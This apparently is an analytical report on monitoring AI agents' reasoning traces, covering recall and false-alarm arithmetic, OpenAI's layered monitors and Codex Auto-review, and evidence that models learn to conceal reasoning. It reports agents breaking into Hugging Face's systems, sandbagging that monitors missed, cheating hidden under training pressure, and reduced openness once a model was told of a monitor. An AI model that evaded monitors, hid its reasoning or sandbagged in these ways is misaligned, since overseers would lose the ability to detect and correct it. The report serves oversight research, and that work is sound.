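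Older models often help produce the test cases. In Anthropic's largest test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up the results that the agent's tools returned, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the simple attacks. A newer model may attack in ways that neither would produce. When researchers stage a trace by telling a model to commit sabotage, the model may write about the sabotage simply because the instruction mentioned it. The monitor will then find it more easily than a plan that the model produced unprompted.

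The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its evaluations. OpenAI also notes that better-aligned models misbehave less often in tests, which leaves researchers fewer cases from which to measure recall. Researchers can still test whether a monitor follows ordinary reasoning, such as which theorem a model used, but the company says nobody knows how well these tests predict failures in real use.

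Real incidents would be better evidence, but a test set built from them leaves out the ones nobody noticed. An incident also stops being a fair test once the developer has learned from it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' traces, would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. That is encouraging because the danger was real and a day is plenty of time to stop an agent. But OpenAI overhauled its response after the incident and knew what to look for. Even if the test were fair, one case is compatible with almost any miss rate.

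### What developers should disclose

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that developers publish figures that would let outsiders follow these changes from one model to the next. They scored 21 possible indicators for usefulness and practicality and chose five. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and relevant details of the model's design. They would also report how readable the traces are, how faithful they are, how much dangerous behaviour the monitor catches, and how much the trace improves on watching actions alone.

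The proposal treats detection as the "bottom-line" indicator, because a model can have readable and apparently faithful traces and still get past its monitor. Developers would report the share of harmful behaviours that their monitor misses on standard scenarios with a common set of threat types. They would also have to explain any important difference between the monitor they tested and the one they use, such as Anthropic's untested filter.

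OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some detection results, but they use different tasks, monitors and scores, so nobody can compare the results properly. None reports all five indicators, though each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, so that developers can adopt better ones and have less chance to game them. This flexibility will make results harder to compare, even when developers test for the same types of threat.

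Developers who report a miss rate should also publish the number of cases and the number of separate scenarios behind it, since five catches out of five and 300 out of 300 both give a miss rate of zero. For each scenario, they should report how often the monitor caught the attack across repeated runs, because an average over all scenarios would hide any in which the attack always gets through. If the monitor is supposed to stop the system, they should also report how many of its flags came early enough to prevent the harm.

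Davies and Bearman ask for a comparison that directly addresses Howe and Carroll's finding. When developers report how much the trace helps, they should include a scenario with biased reasoning and give the result for each scenario as well as the overall gain. Otherwise, an average gain could hide a kind of case in which the trace makes the monitor worse.

Publishing bad results may not be enough to change what developers do. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and drew considerable criticism for it, but released the model.

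## False alarms and the choice of a threshold

In the earlier example, where 20 of the 1,000 sessions were dangerous, nearly three of every four alarms were false. Attempts by a model to steal its own weights should be far rarer than that, so a monitor set to catch most of them would raise many more false alarms for each real one.

### Ten thousand false stops

Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average it will stop 9.5 of the dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one stop in 1,050 is justified.

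The false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 1,000, to around one in a million, for a stop to be as likely right as wrong. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 10 dangerous sessions, the share of stops that were justified would rise only from one in 1,050 to about one in 1,000.

Reviewing 10,000 stops at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year for one person. A large company can afford to hire a reviewer for this. But the reviewer would have to clear about 1,000 harmless sessions for every dangerous one, and might well clear the dangerous one by mistake.

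Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions by agents inside the company over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts that needed human review, and none triggered the highest level. That is at most one alert in 10,000 sessions, a tenth of the rate in the example, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. But a monitor that misses a lot of misbehavior also raises few alerts, so the count alone doesn't show that this one worked well.

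The 0.1% in the example is a rate per session, but a monitor may check a long session many times. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the monitor will wrongly stop about 18% of harmless sessions within 200 checks (1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>). An agent checked every half hour reaches 200 checks in just over four days. To get a rate of 0.1% per session of that length, the developer would need a monitor that raises a false alarm in only one check in 200,000.

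In practice the checks aren't independent. If something about a job sets off the monitor, it will probably do so again at the next check. False alarms then affect fewer than 18% of the sessions, but users whose jobs trigger them may find the agent almost unusable.

### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms happen because the monitor misreads the trace, and a better monitor would avoid them. Others happen even when it reads the trace correctly. The most troublesome of these probably come from models that consider a forbidden act and reject it, like the backup agent that worked out how to send its weights away, then decided to report the gap. If one in 500 harmless sessions contains a passage like that, and the monitor flags half of those sessions, its false-positive rate is at least 0.1% even if it never misreads a trace.

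An intention rule would avoid most of these alarms, but it depends on the agent reporting its intentions truthfully. The developer could instead make the agent wait for approval before each action. The monitor could then let the agent continue after it says it has rejected a plan, and block the first action that carried out the plan. This approach slows the agent down, and it fails if that action looks harmless on its own.

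Legitimate security work causes false alarms for a different reason. An agent used to look for weaknesses in a company's network writes the same steps as an agent breaking in. The first is harmless because the network's owner has given permission, but the trace may contain no evidence of that. A developer can set a higher threshold for customers with proven permission, but it has to check the proof, since an attacker would also claim to be a tester.

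Monitors can also mistake ordinary exploration for a fault. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reads each step of a trace as the model writes it and interrupts the model when a step goes wrong. Its instructions include rules against flagging a model that is only trying out an idea, and Wang and colleagues report that it almost never flagged correct reasoning. However, it checks for nine kinds of bad reasoning, such as calculation errors, endless loops and drifting away from the task, whether the model or an attacker caused them. A logically sound plan to steal weights would be outside its scope, so its low false-alarm rate is only a loose guide to the rate a monitor for dangerous plans could achieve.

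A monitor that almost never raises a false alarm on a small test can still cause many false stops when it runs on millions of sessions. Two false alarms in 193 clean traces, for example, would be a rate of 1.04%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13% to 3.7%. Over 10 million harmless sessions, that range corresponds to between about 13,000 and 370,000 false stops. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million harmless sessions without a false alarm.

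Developers can measure false alarms far more precisely than misses because ordinary use provides many sessions, almost all of them harmless. The share of all sessions that the monitor flags is therefore nearly the same as its false-positive rate.

The number of false alarms needed to reach a given recall also depends on the behaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had five models review records of agents at work that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking but only about 80% of the sandbagging. They may catch less sandbagging in real use, because researchers had typically produced the test examples by telling a model to sandbag and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. A 5% false-positive rate would also mean 500,000 false stops in 10 million harmless sessions.

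Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the records. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but a developer still has to decide whether to count a refusal as a flag, which adds false alarms, or as a pass, which adds misses.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A monitor that is wrong in more than 99.9% of its stops may still be well worth having, because a missed catastrophe can cost so much more than a false stop. Let *p* be the probability that a session is dangerous, given what the monitor has seen. Let *C* be the cost of a false stop and *L* the loss that a true stop averts. If the operator stops the session, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the operator lets it run, the expected loss is *pL*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

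*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a false stop costs $100 and a correct stop prevents a $10 million loss, the operator should stop any session with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous.

The monitor's score usually isn't a probability, so the operator has to convert it into one. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is in dangerous sessions than in harmless ones. The operator multiplies the odds of danger before seeing the score by this ratio to get the odds after seeing it. If one session in a million is dangerous and the threshold for stopping is 1 in 100,000, a score only about ten times as common in dangerous sessions as in harmless ones justifies a stop.

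By this standard, the monitor with 10,000 false stops stops the system too rarely. Its false stops cost $1 million, and its true stops avert $95 million in losses. The table adds invented results for two lower thresholds. Each row gives the change from the row above, except the first, which gives the change from having no monitor.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Extra loss averted | Extra cost of false stops |
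|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | $95 million | $1 million |
| 98% | 0.3% | $3 million | $2 million |
| 99% | 0.8% | $1 million | $5 million |

The operator should accept the 20,000 additional false stops in the second row, but not the 50,000 in the third. The flags added by the lowest threshold are only twice as common in dangerous sessions as in harmless ones, and the required ratio is 10. An operator who looked at all the flags together could easily miss this, because their overall ratio at the lowest threshold is still about 124.

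*L* is the loss that the stop averts, which can be much less than the total loss from the catastrophe. If half of the flags on dangerous sessions come too late, *L* halves and the required likelihood ratio doubles to 20.

*C* can also be larger than it looks, because people who tire of interruptions may turn the protection off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex had to ask the user before doing anything outside its sandbox, often just a mundane network call or a simple script. Frustrated users switched to a full-access mode, where nothing in the environment restricted the agent. If 10% of users turned off a monitor with 95% recall, and their sessions were as dangerous as everyone else's, the monitor would catch only 85.5% of all dangerous sessions,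 fewer than a monitor with 90% recall that everybody left on.

### When nobody knows the base rate or the loss

The cost rule needs numbers that developers mostly don't have. For a rare danger, the required likelihood ratio is roughly

*C* / (*bL*),

where *b* is the base rate. In the example, *bL* is $10, the expected loss from an average session before any monitor has looked at it. If the true figure could be 100 times higher or lower, the required ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 1,000. A ratio of 0.1 would mean stopping even sessions that look considerably safer than average. At that point the developer shouldn't be running the system without better protection, and no choice of threshold will fix that.

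Monitors can help estimate the base rate of misbehaviour if it is common enough. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 8% of sessions. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share leaves 3 percentage points, and dividing that by the difference between recall and false-positive rate (75%) gives a base rate of 4%. Hall and Thompson recommend this use because they don't think the models they tested are good enough where a developer has to catch nearly every case. The method won't work for misbehaviour that occurs in one session in a million, which would raise the flagged share only from 5% to 5.000075%.

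The base rate can also change suddenly. Many agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so finding one dangerous session should have made every other session in that evaluation look far more suspicious. After a confirmed case, an operator should be willing to stop related sessions on very weak evidence or none.

Some developers may prefer to fix the recall first, for example at 99%, and accept whatever false alarms result. This suits Schulz's kind of safety case, which allows almost no misses. The developer then doesn't need *b* or *L*, but does need a trustworthy estimate of recall, and may end up with far more false alarms than is practical.

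Setting a fixed recall also implies a dollar value for the harm. In the table, the step from 98% to 99% recall has a likelihood ratio of 2. With a base rate of one in a million and $100 per false stop, a developer who insists on that step values the loss from one dangerous session at $50 million or more. That figure may well be right for stolen weights, but it is surely wrong for a broken test script. A developer who can't estimate *L* directly can at least check whether the implied figure is plausible.

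Another method starts from the review budget. If the staff can review 500 sessions a week, they set the threshold to produce 500 flags. This is always feasible and needs no estimate of *b*, *L* or recall. It also makes good use of the reviewers' time, as long as the monitor ranks the most dangerous sessions highest. But the number of reviews stays the same when the number of dangerous sessions rises. A new customer with a lot of legitimate security work could also fill the list with false alarms and push a real attack off it.

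The review budget is therefore a poor way to decide when to stop a system, though it is sensible for choosing what people should read afterwards. For catastrophes, setting a minimum recall is safer than using an invented base rate, provided the developer works out how many false alarms that recall would produce. The cost rule works best for ordinary misbehaviour, where the developer has seen enough cases to estimate how often it happens and how much harm it does.

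### Cheaper responses than a stop

All of these methods become easier if a false alarm costs less, and a developer can often reduce that cost by choosing a milder response. Suppose an alert takes $20 of a responder's time and prevents the harm in half of the dangerous sessions, because the responder is sometimes too late. A pause costs $100 and always prevents the harm. With the same $10 million loss, an alert is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 250,000. Compared with an alert, a pause costs another $80 if the alarm is false and averts another $5 million of expected loss if it is real, so a pause becomes the better choice once the probability exceeds about 1 in 62,500.

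Very cheap responses can be justified without evidence of danger. If sessions lose $10 on average, a check that reliably prevents the loss and costs less than $10 is worth applying to every session.

OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex works somewhat like this. When the agent tries to act outside its sandbox, a second agent approves or denies that one action, and the rest of the session continues. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under the old default, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

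Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review still catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", a much weaker claim than high recall. Auto-review examines only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so it doesn't review harmful actions inside it. But because it interrupts users so rarely, they have less reason to choose full access, and that may prevent more harm than a stricter reviewer would.

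### OpenAI's layered monitors

Staged monitoring lets a developer start with a sensitive check and remove most of the false alarms before they reach a person. OpenAI described its own version on 29 October 2026, and two news outlets, Diario TI and NDTV Profit, give detailed accounts of its four layers:

- Layer 0 consists of probes on the model's activations. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of many false alarms. Because it is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer.
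- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.
- Layer 3 covers sensitive work, such as training runs and evaluations. It compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person.

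The later layers should be good at removing false alarms that come from missing context. For example, an investigator can look up an evaluation's purpose and find that OpenAI had asked the agent to attack the system. NDTV Profit reports that the largest reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI plans to check them at least every 30 minutes.

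According to Diario TI, OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates, so the rates in the next table are hypothetical. The probes catch 98% of dangerous sessions, and the reviewer and investigator each catch 95% of the dangerous sessions that reach them. The probes pass on 5% of the harmless sessions they receive, the reviewer 2% and the investigator 1%. The table leaves out the random sample.

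| Still under suspicion | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| After the probes | 9.8 | 500,000 |
| After the reviewer | 9.3 | 10,000 |
| After the investigator | 8.8 | 100 |

People now have to deal with about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. But the system catches a dangerous session only if every stage flags it, so the system's recall is the product of the stages' recalls, 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 88%. Although each stage catches at least 95% of the dangerous sessions it receives, the system misses 12% of them overall. A fourth stage with a recall of 95% would lower the system's recall to 84%.

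If 98%, 95% and 95% were instead each stage's recall on all dangerous sessions, the system's overall recall would depend on whether the stages miss the same ones. If they do, it could be as high as 95%, because a session the probes miss is already lost, whether or not the reviewer would have missed it too. Shared blind spots are therefore less harmful here than when a developer repeats a check to catch what the last one missed.

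At the costs used earlier, the staged system would be worse than the single monitor with 95% recall and 10,000 false stops. It saves about $1 million in false stops but misses about 0.66 more dangerous sessions, an expected loss of $6.6 million. This comparison assumes that people reviewing the single monitor's 10,000 stops never release a dangerous session by mistake. If they wrongly release more than about 7% of the dangerous sessions it stops, the staged system catches more. Reviewers could easily make that many mistakes when only one stop in 1,050 is real.

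### What the 5% sample can find

The random sample adds almost nothing to recall. In the example, the probes miss 2% of the dangerous sessions, and the sample includes 5% of those, which raises the first stage's recall from 98% to 98.1%. The sample also nearly doubles the reviewer's work, since 5% of the 9.5 million unflagged sessions is another 475,000 to review.

The sample is mainly useful for estimating how much the probes miss. Each sampled session stands for 20 unflagged ones, so if the later layers find three cases of some misbehaviour in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 60. The true number may be higher, because the later layers can only find misbehaviour they recognise.

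For very rare dangers, the sample is too small even for this. In the example, the probes miss an average of 0.2 dangerous sessions, and the chance that the sample includes a missed one is about 1%. If the 475,000 sampled sessions contain no dangerous ones, the 95% upper limit on dangerous sessions among all those the probes didn't flag is still about 60, six times the 10 in the whole example. A developer can use the sample to discover that the probes miss a common kind of cheating, but would still need simulated attacks to find out whether they would miss a theft.

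### Who gets woken up

Even with these layers, OpenAI has too many false alarms to page its staff around the clock for every alert. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at any hour. For other traffic, OpenAI pages people only during working hours, and it has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. If working hours cover 45 of the 168 hours in a week, an alert at a random time has a 73% chance of falling outside them.

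In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, which left more than 30 hours to stop them. But the incident began in an internal evaluation. Under the current limits, an alert from an evaluation would apparently page someone only during working hours, so an alert on a Friday evening could wait more than 60 hours.

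An automatic pause avoids the wait. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already trigger one, and according to Diario TI, OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would automate a rule its staff already have to follow. It would also make false alarms more disruptive at night, because a job that stops at seven in the evening may stay idle until the next morning.

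For outside customers, a version of OpenAI's system can pause a conversation and show the user why, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. The user can clear a false alarm quickly and often knows better than OpenAI whether the agent had permission, but a careless user can also clear a real alarm.

### What monitoring costs in computing power

A monitor uses computing power even when it raises no alarms. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate from August that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, not to the company's total. The increase varies widely between kinds of work. If a session costs $1 to run, the extra 20% comes to $2 million over 10 million sessions, twice the cost of the 10,000 false stops. The estimate predates the October description,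 so the current figure may be different.

Running probes first reduces the computing power that monitoring needs. Suppose that having a language model read a session takes half as much computing power as running the session. Reading every session would add 50%. If the probes and the random sample pass on about 10% of sessions, the reading adds only 5%. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of papers from January 2026, describes systems from two other companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that also run probes first and use a language model for suspicious cases. Both are designed to detect misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking, and neither deals with a model that learns to evade its probes.

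Anthropic has also tried having the model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each reply that prompts Claude to say whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

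These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for automatic stops, since it would mean 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. When people review the flagged conversations instead, the urgency score helps them decide which to read first. The method is also better suited to detecting misuse than misalignment. Claude has no obvious reason to protect a user who asks for help with a crime, but a model trying to steal its own weights would have a strong incentive to report that nothing was wrong.

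## Whether models learn to conceal dangerous reasoning

Researchers mostly measure recall on models that have no particular reason to hide anything. The earlier formula for recall, *dq* + (1 − *d*)*u*, shows how much recall can fall if a model starts concealing its reasoning. Suppose that in testing a model states its forbidden reasoning in 95% of dangerous episodes, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 20% of the others. Recall is 91%. If the model then conceals its reasoning in half of the episodes where it would previously have stated it, recall falls to 56%, even with the same monitor and threshold. The operator would see fewer flags, as they would if the model were behaving better.

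Recall could fall like this for three reasons. Training may penalise the contents of the trace. The wording may drift unintentionally into encoded reasoning, which a monitor can't understand. Or the model may gain enough control over its trace to leave things out deliberately.

### Training against the monitor

Baker and colleagues found that when training uses a monitor to penalise a model for stating an intention to cheat, the model can get its reward back by leaving the statement out and cheating anyway. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI described the same problem in October 2026 when it explained why it keeps its monitors' findings out of the reward.

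A developer who trains this way also loses a way to notice the problem. The monitor raises fewer alarms whether or not the model's behavior has improved, so the developer needs other evidence, such as tests of whether the code really works. A stronger trace monitor wouldn't help much if the intention no longer appears in the text.

### How a stop can train concealment

Halting can also create pressure to conceal reasoning, even if the monitor's score never enters the reward. If a monitor halts an episode partway, there is no finished result to grade. Whether the developer counts the episode as a failure or drops it from training, only attempts that avoid being halted can earn a reward.

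Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to cheat during training and states its plan in 95 of them. The monitor stops 90% of the stated attempts and none of the other five, so on average 9.5 stated attempts and five unstated ones earn a reward. The table shows what happens if each new round of cheating has the same mix of stated and unstated attempts as those rewarded in the round before.

| Round | Cheats with a stated plan | Recall |
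|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 86% |
| Second | 66% | 59% |
| Third | 16% | 14% |

The speed in this example is invented, because real training doesn't copy rewarded attempts in exact proportion. But the example shows that a better monitor can make the problem worse. If the monitor stopped 99% instead of 90% of the cheats with a stated plan, their share of all cheats would fall to 16% after one round instead of two.

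The table leaves out honest attempts, which can also earn the reward. If the model can solve the task honestly, taking away the reward for cheating may lead it to do so. Counting stopped episodes as failures helps because it discourages the cheating that the monitor catches, whereas dropping those episodes doesn't. On a task with no honest solution, though, only concealed cheating is rewarded.

Halting a model after training does not change its weights, so it does not by itself create pressure to conceal dangerous reasoning. That pressure returns if the developer trains the next model only on sessions that ran to completion, or keeps retraining until the alarms stop.

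### OpenAI's rule for flagged samples

When a training episode triggers a misalignment monitor, OpenAI keeps both the episode and its original reward, NDTV Profit reports. The monitoring is asynchronous, so training continues while the monitors and investigators work.

The obvious drawback is that OpenAI may knowingly reward a cheat. This adds no incentive to hide cheating, but the model may cheat more. The developer can limit the damage by repairing the task so that the cheat no longer works. Later attempts to use the cheat then earn no reward, whether or not their traces mention it, so the repair doesn't encourage concealment in the same way.

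The rule also causes delay. A monitor that works alongside training can't prevent a harmful action the agent takes before the alert. That may be acceptable when an agent cheats in a sealed coding exercise, but not when it is escaping its sandbox.

A permanent stop can't follow the rule, because the episode never reaches the result that would determine its reward, but a pause can if the episode later resumes and stays in the training data. So during training, a developer has good reason to prefer pauses and to end episodes permanently only for serious breaches. Ending ten episodes in ten million probably puts little pressure on the model to conceal its reasoning, but ending every episode that contains a cheat could create strong pressure.

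### Traces that reached the graders by accident

Developers can break such a rule without noticing. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders in its reinforcement learning had been able to read the traces of the models they were grading. A grader is a language model that scores an attempt, and the score helps set the reward. OpenAI found the error by building a system to detect it and running that system on past training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the grading probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor.

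Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

His remaining doubts are about effects too small for the tests to detect. OpenAI had compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the trace and had slightly different prompts. But if the two graders without the trace disagreed 3% of the time, for example, the comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing it.

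Even a 1% effect could matter because leading developers train on an enormous scale. Redwood Research guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens, and that up to 1.5 billion of them could have carried this pressure. That might be more reinforcement learning than in almost any of the research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI responded with experiments, all but one of which put pressure on more samples than any of the released models had received. The experiments didn't substantially change the features OpenAI examined, such as how confident the trace sounds, but other features could change faster. For example, a model that mentioned a misaligned goal in one trace in 1,000 might stop doing so, and the published evidence wouldn't reveal it.

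Redwood Research's reviewer gives roughly a 3% chance that the grading taught these models to suppress such goals or other worrying things. Even if it did, he expects that their traces would probably still show attempts to do damage. The accident therefore matters more for researchers trying to learn a model's goals from its traces than for a mechanism that stops the model from carrying out a plan.

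Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. It affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training.

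Keeping traces away from graders may not be enough to prevent a model from learning to conceal its reasoning. A new model can inherit an older model's habits if developers train it on the older model's output. Rewarding a model for its answers can also affect its traces, since the same network writes both. Redwood Research thinks either effect could matter more than the accidental grading did. A developer who finds no grading error therefore still has to test the traces.

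### Drift into encoded reasoning

A trace can also become harder to read even if training doesn't penalise the reasoning in it. If the reward depends only on the final result, training does little to preserve ordinary English, and the model may use abbreviations that a monitor can't interpret. The forbidden reasoning is then still in the trace, but recall falls because the monitor can't recognise it.

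According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. People can generally still follow its reasoning, and AISI expects that some of the odd phrases would make sense to someone who knew the context. But AISI based that assessment on single exchanges. It has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, which is where a monitor for agents would have to read it.

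To test whether Astra could also hide a second meaning in normal-looking text, OpenAI gave it an ordinary software task together with a secret maths problem. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need its trace to solve them. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its trace and its actions always noticed.

That is good evidence that Astra can't yet hide long calculations. It is weaker evidence that Astra can't hide dangerous plans, because the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, and maths stands out in a software task. A plan to misuse a server might not stand out in a trace that is already about servers.

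### What CoT-Control measured

A model can deliberately conceal its reasoning only if it can control what it writes in its trace. Yueh-Han Chen, McCarthy and colleagues measured this ability in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a study with OpenAI from March 2026. Their test suite, CoT-Control, pairs standard benchmark problems with instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid the word "chromosome" while solving a genetics problem. A model's score is the share of its traces that comply.

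The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the suite has more than 14,000 tasks and that scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most models scored below 10%, although they followed the same sort of instruction in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. OpenAI's own summary, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, gives more than 13,000 tasks and a top score of 15.4% among current frontier models. The top score is probably lower there because it excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already an old model by then.

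The models' failures didn't come from misunderstanding the instruction. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its trace that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. Stronger models were also more likely to discuss the instruction in the trace even when told not to, which a monitor could easily detect.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning each reduced control. Further reinforcement learning cut the score of one small model, a version of OLMo-3-7B trained on maths, by more than a factor of ten. Telling models in the prompt that someone was monitoring them raised scores by at most four percentage points.

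Claude 3.7 Sonnet's high score may be a result of training. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues hypothesize that Anthropic put training pressure on the reasoning traces of its earlier Claude models but not on those of later ones, which scored lower.

OpenAI concluded that models' control of their traces was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay that way. It also called the test a proxy. A model might be better or worse at hiding a plan than at avoiding a word on request. The Decoder adds that the study didn't try to train models in this control.

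### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI ran the question-answering part of CoT-Control on Astra. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In a separate test, AISI measured rates of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. These figures can't fairly be compared with the March scores, because control depends heavily on the length of the trace. But OpenAI's comparison of the three models uses traces of similar length, and it shows a very large increase.

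Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, contrary to what the OLMo result seemed to suggest, and OpenAI doesn't know why. The company is "fairly confident" that significant direct grading of traces isn't the cause, and "quite confident" that the architecture isn't either. OpenAI's November study finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase control, so developers shouldn't expect ordinary training to keep it low.

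Astra was also harder to monitor in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out the evidence a monitor needed, and some traces were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap mostly disappeared for longer ones. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions in which the patient expressed an opinion. In those cases, Astra's trace gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that researchers had influenced by changing the prompt.

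OpenAI then told Astra to attack a honeypot, a target planted for the test. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the prompt also mentioned this monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor's recall fell substantially. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still had a recall of 100%. The drop in the first monitor's recall is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on the trace alone, because Astra became less open without being told to. But OpenAI had ordered the attack, so the test doesn't show that Astra would choose to attack anything.

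Seeing the actions helped much less with sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and mentioning the monitor made little difference. When the prompt asked Astra to avoid detection, a trace monitor looking specifically for sandbagging caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which read the whole record, did no better on the knowledge questions and caught 2.1% of the sandbagging on the coding tasks. Even when Astra wasn't trying to hide, this layer caught less than half of the coding cases.

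These results fit the earlier distinction between plans and motives. A model's actions can reveal a concealed plan to attack a server, but they reveal much less about a concealed motive for answering wrongly.

Astra may not be an isolated case. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

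### How long a recall figure stays valid

Recall has no shelf life in months. A figure applies to one version of a model, one monitor and the conditions of the test, and OpenAI's results show how much a change in any of these can matter. The same trace monitor that caught every honeypot attack missed some of them after one sentence about monitoring appeared in the prompt. A developer should measure recall again when any of the following happens:

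- The developer releases a new model or trains the current one further, especially with reinforcement learning or on another model's output.
- Someone discovers that traces, or a monitor's verdicts on them, have affected rewards or the choice of training data.
- The model's usual reasoning length changes, including when an operator selects a lower reasoning effort.
- Traces become emptier or harder to read, or the model's control over them rises.
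- The model gains access to information about the monitor, in its prompt or through its tools.
- Flags become rarer without other evidence, such as network logs or planted tests, that misbehaviour has fallen too.

The new test should also measure recall when the model knows about the monitor and when the prompt asks it to evade detection. The ordinary recall figure may be good enough for accidental misbehaviour, but a safety case for a model that might hide catastrophic behaviour should use the lowest of the three figures.

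Developers don't need to run a full test on every new version during training. Suppose recall was 90%, and a developer runs 50 independent dangerous cases on each new version and plans a full test if the monitor misses 11 or more. If recall is still 90%, the small test will trigger a full one less than 1% of the time. If recall has fallen to 70%, it will do so about 92% of the time. A fall from 90% to 85% would usually go unnoticed, so a developer who needs very high recall would have to use many more cases.

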